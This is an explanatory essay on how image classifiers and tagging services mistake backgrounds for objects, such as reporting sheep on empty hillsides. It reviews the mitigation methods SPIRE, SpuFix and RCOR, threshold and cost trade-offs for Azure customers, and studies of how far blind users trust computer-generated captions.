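Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, have such a test. Their method, SPIRE, works on pairs of objects, for example tennis rackets and people. It first masks the people in pictures that show both and counts how often the model changes its answer about the racket, which in this case was 63 per cent of the time. It then edits training pictures to fill the rare groups. In a small example with 200 pictures, the groups change like this:

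| Pictures with | Original | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

Editing can create a new shortcut. If the developer only ever covers people in pictures of rackets, every grey box appears next to a racket, and the network can learn that grey boxes mean rackets. SPIRE therefore tries to add equally many edited pictures with and without the racket. (The 2,600 photographs of each kind in the sheep example come from the same rule.)

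To measure false detections, Plumb and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on pictures with neither object to its accuracy on pictures with only the misleading one. They call the difference the hallucination gap. They calculated it on unedited photographs so that a model couldn't do well by recognising the edits. Because the gap depends on the threshold, they averaged it over many thresholds.

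A search of about 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO found 29 in which removing one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40 per cent of the time. In one of these pairs, the model used sheep as a cue for dogs. Retraining the relevant part of the last layer on the edited pictures shrank the average hallucination gap by 28.1 per cent and the matching gap for missed detections by 14.2 per cent. On ordinary COCO pictures, the model's average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections over all thresholds, fell only from 64.1 to 63.7.

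This is the best evidence here that changing the training data reduces false detections in pictures without the object, but almost three-quarters of the gap remained. The cues were also objects that software can cut out of a photograph, which isn't possible when the cue is the landscape itself, such as a hillside. A second experiment came closer to scenery: a model had to distinguish runways from streets, with airplanes as the misleading cue. The gap shrank by 75.5 per cent, but average precision on ordinary pictures fell by 2.2 points.

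SPIRE normally needs the exact outline of every object. One variant needs only labels for whether the misleading object is present, and it edits the network's features instead of the picture. For tennis rackets, the variant shrank the hallucination gap by 44.9 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for the full method, though this result is for only one pair of objects.

### Subtracting the cue from the score

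A developer who has already found a spurious component can remove it without any training. The search that turned up the bird feeder splits the score for a class into contributions $\alpha_l(x)$, one for each component. SpuFix, by Neuhaus and colleagues, subtracts the contributions that a person has marked as spurious, but only where they are positive:

$$z_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=z_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),0\}$$

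$S_k$ is the set of marked components for class $k$. If the feeder contributes 5 points to a total "hummingbird" score of 7, the corrected score is 2. Images of real hummingbirds at feeders lose the same 5 points, so the model has to recognise the birds by their own features.

The components come from one robust network, but SpuFix can be transferred to others. For each marked component, it finds the direction in the new model's features that varies most closely with that component across the class's training pictures. It then subtracts that direction's contribution instead of the component's.

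Neuhaus and colleagues tested the result on Spurious ImageNet, where an AUC of 1 means a model always scores the real object higher than the cue alone.

| Model | AUC before | AUC after | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet only | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
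| ConvNeXt-L, larger ImageNet first | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | 0.912 | 0.914 | 88.2% | 88.2% |

For the robust network, the share of wrong orderings falls from 37 to 24 per cent, a large drop for a method that needs no training and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. For the strongest models, the share hardly changes. They had less error to correct, but a gain of 0.002 or 0.003 leaves most of it in place. Perhaps one matched direction captures only part of how a different network represents feeders. The test also covers only cues that the search had already found, so it doesn't measure the effect on others.

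SpuFix is probably a poor fit for grass. The contributions $\alpha_l$ measure how far a picture departs from the average for its class, and only the excess over that average gets subtracted. In the earlier feeder example, the average was 0.9, so SpuFix removes 5.1 of the 6 points that a feeder adds. Grass adds 5.9 points in the sheep example but has an average of 5.6, so SpuFix removes only 0.3. The empty field would go from 52 to 44 per cent. (This assumes that grass has a component to itself, which a real network need not give it.)

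### Looking at the object separately

All of these methods weaken the background's influence on the score, even where the background is useful. Janouskova and colleagues try to keep the useful part with their 2025 method, RCOR. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016) had already trained separate networks on the objects and backgrounds of ImageNet, but it used boxes that people had drawn, whereas RCOR finds them automatically.

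A detector called OWLv2 proposes boxes that seem to contain an object of any kind, each with a score $w_k$ for how object-like it looks. The classifier labels every box separately, with confidence $p_k$, and the method keeps the box with the highest product $w_kp_k$. The classifier also labels the whole picture, with confidence $p_F$. The label from the box wins if

$$w_kp_k>w_1p_F,$$

where $w_1$ is the highest object score in the picture, and otherwise the label for the whole picture stands.

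With a single box, the object scores cancel and the rule gives the more confident label. It gets both earlier CLIP examples right because it takes "apple" from the box and "car" from the whole picture.

These are the accuracies for ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, a small convolutional network, with no further training:

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Box only | RCOR | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
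| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in odd positions) | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen because classifiers fail) | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

RCOR does better than using the whole picture in every row, and it loses no accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. But the last column shows that cutting off the edges of the picture achieves most of the gain on two of the three difficult sets. Much of the benefit on those two may come from making the object larger, which doesn't require a detector. Finding the object makes a large difference only on ImageNet-A.

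Combining the two labels also reintroduces some of the misleading background. On Spawrious, the set of generated dogs on misleading backgrounds, a ResNet-50 scored 80.9 per cent after training on whole pictures, 96.4 per cent on boxes alone, and 91.9 per cent with RCOR. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.5 per cent with whole pictures, 92.1 per cent with boxes, and 91.4 per cent with both.

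The results depend on the detector finding the right box. On Hard ImageNet, a set of objects with strong background cues, the accuracy of SigLIP2 (a newer model of the same type as CLIP) fell from 74.4 to 57.3 per cent when it was given only the boxes, and RCOR raised it to 73.1 per cent. Results improved when the researchers specified which object the detector should look for, so they blame the detector. RCOR slightly lowered a very large classifier's ImageNet accuracy, from 90.1 to 89.3 per cent.

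None of these tests includes an empty field, where no box would be right. RCOR always evaluates the most object-like box, which might hold a boulder, and otherwise falls back on the whole picture, where the grass can produce "sheep" as before. A tagging service could instead print "sheep" only if a box supports it. That should stop most false tags on bare hillsides, but it would also lose distant flocks that the detector misses. The choice of detector would matter too, because Grounding DINO, which Janouskova and colleagues also tried, tends to report with high confidence whatever object the prompt names, whether or not it is there.

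### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Training | Must someone know the cue? | Tested on scenes without the object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added photographs | Verified absence in each empty scene | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Group DRO | Group of every training picture | Whole network | Yes | Not in these studies |
| JTT | Groups in the validation set | Whole network, twice | Yes, to choose settings | Not in these studies |
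| Last-layer retraining | Groups in a smaller set | Last layer | Yes | Not in these studies |
| SPIRE | Outlines of objects | Last layer | No, it searches labelled objects | Yes |
| SpuFix | A person's judgement of each component | None | Yes, from an earlier search | Yes |
| RCOR | None | Optional | No | No |

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) places JTT and last-layer retraining among the methods that need group labels only for the validation set, the pictures a developer uses to choose settings. Even this limited use of labels can greatly affect accuracy. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, *SAGE* lists JTT's worst-group accuracy as 81.1 per cent with group labels in the validation set and 40.6 per cent without them.

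Most of the methods also correct only the cue that someone has named, and the network may then rely more on another cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma: Shortcuts Come in Multiples Where Mitigating One Amplifies Others* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), Wang and Lu's source for UrbanCars, describes this problem.

The same thing can happen when a developer adds the wrong empty fields. Suppose, as before, that stone walls are three times as common in the photographs of sheep on grass as in the 450 empty fields, say 30 per cent against 10, so that an empty field with a wall scores 76 per cent. The developer then adds 675 photographs of lawns and golf courses, none of which has a wall. The score of a field without a wall falls from 45 to 24 per cent because grass now counts for less. But a field with a wall still scores 76 per cent, because the weight of the wall has risen by exactly as much as the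 weight of the grass has fallen. To lower that score, the developer needs photographs of walled hillsides where sheep usually graze, taken when no sheep were there.

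## What can someone who only uses the service do?

A customer can't retrain the model, but can set the threshold, ignore some tags and check others before anyone relies on them. These steps can remove many false detections, but they usually mean missing more real sheep or paying people to look at photographs.

Microsoft describes several of these options in its transparency note for the Azure service, which tells customers what the service can and can't do. Microsoft advises customers to have people label a representative set of photographs, then adjust the threshold until the balance between wrong tags and missed objects suits the customer's needs. It also recommends using only the tags that an application needs. It rules out medical diagnosis and the identification of people, and it warns against using the output to award or deny benefits without human oversight.

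The note is less clear about scores. In one place a score is an estimate of how likely a tag is to be correct, and in another it "represents the accuracy of a prediction as a percentage". The second description holds only if the model is calibrated for the customer's own photographs. Microsoft says it measures precision and recall on several sets of images, but the note gives no results, so customers can't look up how often the service reports absent sheep. The closest the note comes to the problem is a warning that a model trained on a customer's own pictures may rely on "arbitrary characteristics that your images have in common". Grass is one such characteristic in photographs of sheep, and a model that Microsoft trains can rely on it too.

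### Is the service still available?

Microsoft promises to support the service's existing customers until 25 September 2028, after which requests will fail. Nothing on its migration page indicates whether new customers can still join. Shane must have used a version earlier than 3.0, which came out in 2020, two years after her post. Microsoft scheduled versions 1.0 to 3.1 to shut down on 13 September 2026, so the interface she used should already be gone.

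For tagging and captioning, Microsoft suggests replacing the service with either the GPT models on its Foundry platform or Content Understanding, a ready-made service that also uses generative models. Either is a bigger change than moving to a new version of the same service. A model that answers in text may not return a score for each tag, and without scores the customer cannot set a threshold. Multimodal models also report objects that are not there, as the tests above showed.

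Customers who want to train their own model have fewer options than the transparency note suggests. The note still recommends the service's customization feature, which Microsoft withdrew in early 2025 in favour of a separate product, Custom Vision. Microsoft will end support for Custom Vision on 25 September 2028, according to its page *What is Custom Vision?*, which directs customers to Azure Machine Learning instead.

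### Moving the threshold

Suppose that a customer has 2,000 photographs of empty fields and 100 of fields with sheep, and tries two thresholds. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Empty fields tagged "sheep" | 240 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| Sheep photographs tagged "sheep" | 95 (95%) | 80 (80%) |
| Share of "sheep" tags that are right | 28% | 57% |

The higher threshold removes 180 false tags but misses 15 more flocks. Even then, 60 of the 140 remaining tags are wrong, because empty fields outnumber flocks by twenty to one. With 80 flocks found, nine in ten tags would be right only if the service tagged at most 8 of the 2,000 empty fields.

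The lower threshold would look much better on a test set with equal numbers of empty fields and flocks, where 89 per cent of the tags would be right. A customer therefore needs to know roughly how common sheep are in the real collection, as well as the two error rates.

A threshold also can't separate photographs that have the same score. Of the 140 photographs tagged at the higher threshold, suppose 60 show flocks close to the camera and score 0.99. The other 20 flocks are too distant for the model to recognise, and their photographs score 0.91 because of the surrounding walls and hills. The 60 empty fields have the same walls and hills, so they also score 0.91. A threshold above 0.91 would remove the empty fields but also the 20 distant flocks, and one below 0.91 would keep all 80 photographs. The customer needs information other than the score to tell them apart.

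### What each mistake costs

Which threshold is better depends on what the tags are for. Let a missed flock cost $m$ times as much as a false tag. In units of one false tag, the lower threshold costs $240+5m$ and the higher one costs $60+20m$, so the lower one is cheaper only when

$$240+5m<60+20m,\quad\text{that is, when } m>12.$$

A farmer searching aerial photographs for lost sheep might well accept a dozen false alarms to avoid missing one flock. In a photo library, a missed flock is probably little worse than a false tag, so the higher threshold is better. Microsoft similarly suggests in its note that a photo-sharing app should favour correct tags, while an insurer processing claims should avoid missing anything and have a person remove the wrong tags.

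A user can also choose never to use the tag, for a total harm of $100m$. This is the least harmful of the three options when $m$ is below 0.75, that is, when a false tag does over a third more harm than a missed flock. Google reportedly chose this option after its photo service labelled two dark-skinned people "gorillas" in 2015. According to a Wired report cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, the company stopped returning the label, even for pictures of gorillas.

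### Checking a tag before using it

A user could accept "sheep" only if the service's object detector also draws a box around an animal. This should reject many bare hillsides, because the detector has to locate something in the picture. But it may also reject real sheep. Microsoft's *Object detection (version 4.0)* warns that the detector generally misses objects that fill less than 5 per cent of the image or stand close together. A box of that size could be about 22 per cent of the picture's width and height, far larger than a sheep on a distant slope, and sheep in a flock tend to stand close together. The detector can find smaller objects, such as a kitchen appliance that fills only about 2 per cent of the picture in Microsoft's own sample output. However, the appliance's score is 0.50, while the two larger objects with clear results, a laptop and a person, score about 0.85.

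The tagger and the detector use separate vocabularies with no formal relationship between them, so a customer may have to decide whether a box labelled "animal" supports the tag "sheep".

If there is a box, the customer can crop the picture to it and send the crop back to the tagging service. This removes most of the grass, so a "sheep" tag on the crop is better evidence of an animal. The check can still fail if the box holds a boulder with grass around it. It can also reject a real sheep that is only a few dozen pixels wide, or one that the model recognised partly from the field, like the car that CLIP mistook for a plug.

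Cutting the whole photograph into tiles avoids the need for a box and makes distant sheep fill more of each picture. But every tile is another chance for a false detection. If the service wrongly tags 1 per cent of empty tiles, and the errors are independent, a photograph cut into twelve tiles has an 11 per cent chance of at least one false tag. Tiles from one field look alike, so their errors would probably occur together and the true figure would be lower.

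A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. A user could add another service with the same rates as the first at its lower threshold, 12 per cent false detections and 95 per cent of flocks found, and accept the tag only when both services report sheep. If their errors are independent, about 29 false tags and 90 correct ones remain, so 76 per cent of the tags are right. If the second service repeats 60 per cent of the first one's false detections, 144 false tags remain, and with 90 flocks still found, only 38 per cent of the tags are right.

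Different companies' services are likely to make the same errors, because their training photographs probably show sheep in much the same places. Bird feeders misled all four ImageNet models in the hummingbird example. Jisc's demonstration makes it easy to check a few photographs for errors that Azure and Amazon share. A customer who plans to rely on two services should measure how often both are wrong about the same empty field.

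The remaining choices are to send the photograph to a person or to withhold the tag. Microsoft suggests using the score to decide, for example by forwarding captions with low scores for review. In the example, 195 photographs score between the two thresholds, and 15 of them show sheep. A person who checks only these will find the 15 flocks, but the customer will still publish 60 false tags on photographs that scored above the higher threshold.

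Checking all 335 photographs tagged at the lower threshold would be better here. At half a minute each, this takes just under three hours, compared with more than 17 for the whole collection. A careful reviewer would remove all 240 false tags and keep the 95 correct ones, but would still miss the 5 flocks in photographs that the service didn't tag.

Silently withholding the tag from the 195 doubtful photographs gives the same result as the higher threshold. The result differs only if the user learns that the tag was uncertain, for instance from a caption like "a grassy hillside, possibly with sheep". That warning won't appear on photographs that the model mislabels with high confidence.

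### When the provider changes the model

These figures apply to only one version of the model, which the provider can replace. According to Microsoft's release notes, version 3.2 of the image analysis interface uses the latest model unless the customer specifies another, and each response includes a field identifying the model that produced it. A customer should record that field and repeat the test whenever it changes. The threshold may also need to change, because a score of 0.9 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.9 from the old one.

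Using the same photographs for each test makes the comparison easier. If the old model tagged sheep in 60 of 500 empty fields and the new one does so in 45, the total suggests a modest improvement. Behind that total, 25 fields could have lost the tag and 10 others gained it. If changing the model made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 60 tests, so the improvement is probably real. The 10 new errors are still worth checking, because they may have something in common that the old model handled well.

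AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, gave Google's vision service two similar pictures of people holding the hand-held thermometers used for coronavirus checks. The service labelled the one with a dark-skinned person "gun" and the one with a light-skinned person "electronic device". In a further test on 3 April 2020, it returned "gun" for a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, but "monocular" when the hand had a salmon-coloured overlay. By 6 April, the service had changed and no longer returned "gun".

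Google called the result unacceptable and apologised. It said it had found some objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", but no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. It also said it had adjusted the confidence scores. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who tried several pictures herself, thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased, and that only more rigorous testing could show otherwise.

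The overlay test is the stronger of the two because it changed the hand but not the thermometer. The hand counts as background here, so the background affected the label in that picture. But both labels were wrong, an overlay changes texture and contrast as well as colour, and one picture can't establish a general pattern. AlgorithmWatch suggests that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data. Like the explanation for Azure's sheep, this is an inference about data that outsiders can't inspect.

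If Google's adjustment lowered the scores for firearms, a customer with a fixed threshold would get fewer false reports of guns, but might also miss more real ones. AlgorithmWatch quotes Deborah Raji, a computer vision specialist at the AI Now Institute, as saying that schools, concert halls and supermarkets in the United States use weapon recognition tools. She thought these tools could easily have the same biases, though the article describes no test of them.

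### People who can't see the picture

Several of these checks need someone who can look at the photograph. A blind person who relies on a caption can't do that, and may have no reason to doubt the caption.

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, studied this with captions from Microsoft's vision service. They first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with captioned pictures. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants that captions could be wrong, and many captions began by stating how confident the program was. The participants still tended to believe the captions, and when one didn't fit the tweet, they looked for an explanation that would connect the two.

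One tweet from Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that "our best days are behind us". Its picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which began "I am not really confident", described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant decided the skateboarder must be an older man. She had said earlier that she only half trusted such captions and always asked her daughter before sharing a picture, but she admitted she would probably have shared this one.

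The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired people, who each rated ten captioned tweets. They assigned people at random to captions that gave the chance of being right or the chance of being wrong, in either numbers or words. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, people who heard the chance of error trusted it less, averaging 1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale. They also found it less helpful for understanding the picture, at 3.4 against 3.8 out of 5. Whether the captions used numbers or words made no significant difference.

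MacLeod and colleagues sensibly recommend wording that stresses the chance of error, but the effects were small, and the wording didn't reduce trust in captions that fitted their tweets. People even found those captions slightly more helpful when they mentioned the chance of error. This is a problem for false reports of sheep, because sheep fit a hillside well. One of the fitting captions in the experiment contained a similar error. The service described two otters in a wildlife photography tweet as a bear swimming in the water.

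The wording also depends on the confidence score, which can be badly wrong. One of the ten pictures showed an alligator crossing a golf course. Microsoft's service described it as "a horse standing on top of a lush green field", with 98 per cent confidence. In one version of the experiment, this caption began with "There's no way I'm wrong about this." An alligator doesn't look much like a horse, so the grass may have contributed to the error, but the researchers didn't investigate the cause. Unlike the empty fields, this picture did contain an animal.

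Newer models describe pictures more accurately, but their users still have trouble noticing errors. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app first described each photograph in one sentence, and the picture fully supported 91.8 per cent of these descriptions. But when people asked further questions, 22.2 per cent of the answers were incorrect, and the app declined to answer in another 10.8 per cent of cases. Some errors were subtle, such as a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

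Participants rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low satisfaction ratings typically came from people who already had some idea of the right answer, so a high rating may only mean that the user didn't notice an error. The study counts errors of every kind and doesn't report how many were caused by the surroundings.

Blind people check descriptions by using other senses, taking another photograph, comparing several apps or asking a sighted person. But *Beyond Being Accurate*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier research in which errors remained hard to detect despite such strategies. Touch and a second photograph also don't help with someone else's holiday picture. People may notice an error when the object doesn't suit its surroundings, such as an accordion in a kitchen, but a flock of sheep on a hillside is plausible.

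Comparing apps is the easiest of these methods to automate. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) had three models describe each of nine pictures three times, and asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims. Participants pointed out an average of 0.53 claims per picture when given a single description, and 2.62 when given a summary of where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed.

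Leaving aside matters of opinion and irrelevant remarks, 13 of the 104 claims that people flagged with the summaries were false alarms, compared with 5 of 23 with single descriptions, so the extra reports weren't just indiscriminate suspicion. But nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one, and the researchers chose difficult pictures and told people to look for errors. The result therefore doesn't show how many errors people would catch in everyday use.

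Of the claims that people flagged when using the summaries, they flagged 94 per cent because the descriptions were inconsistent. If all three models reported the same absent sheep, the summary would list the sheep under "agreements".
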